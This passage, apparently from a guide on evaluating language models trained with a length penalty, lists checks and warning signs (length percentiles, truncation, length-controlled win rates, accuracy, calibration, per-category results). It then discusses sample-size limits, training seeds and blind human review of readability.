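|---|---|---|
| Length distribution | Report the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the mean | Answers to simple and difficult prompts converge on one length |
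| Truncation share | Count answers that reach a generous token limit | The share rises while the mean looks stable |
| Length-controlled win rate | Report it beside the raw rate, using a judge with known length and formatting biases | The raw rate falls sharply and short losing answers lack needed content |
| Factual accuracy | Use open questions with known answers as well as multiple choice | Open-question accuracy falls while multiple-choice accuracy holds |
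| Confidence | Ask for a probability with each answer and compare it with accuracy | Confidence rises or stays level while accuracy falls |
| Results by prompt type | Separate simple questions, difficult problems and requests for detail | A stable average hides a loss in one group |

Sample size limits what these tests can detect. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 56%, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A 15-point drop would be obvious, but a 4-point drop could be chance. Splitting the questions into five equal groups raises the standard error to about 3.5 points within each group. Repeating the training with several seeds is also important, because the same penalty can do more harm in one run than in another.

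None of these measures covers readability, so people should also read a sample of paired answers without knowing which model wrote which. They should mark any missing information and any sentence they had to read twice.
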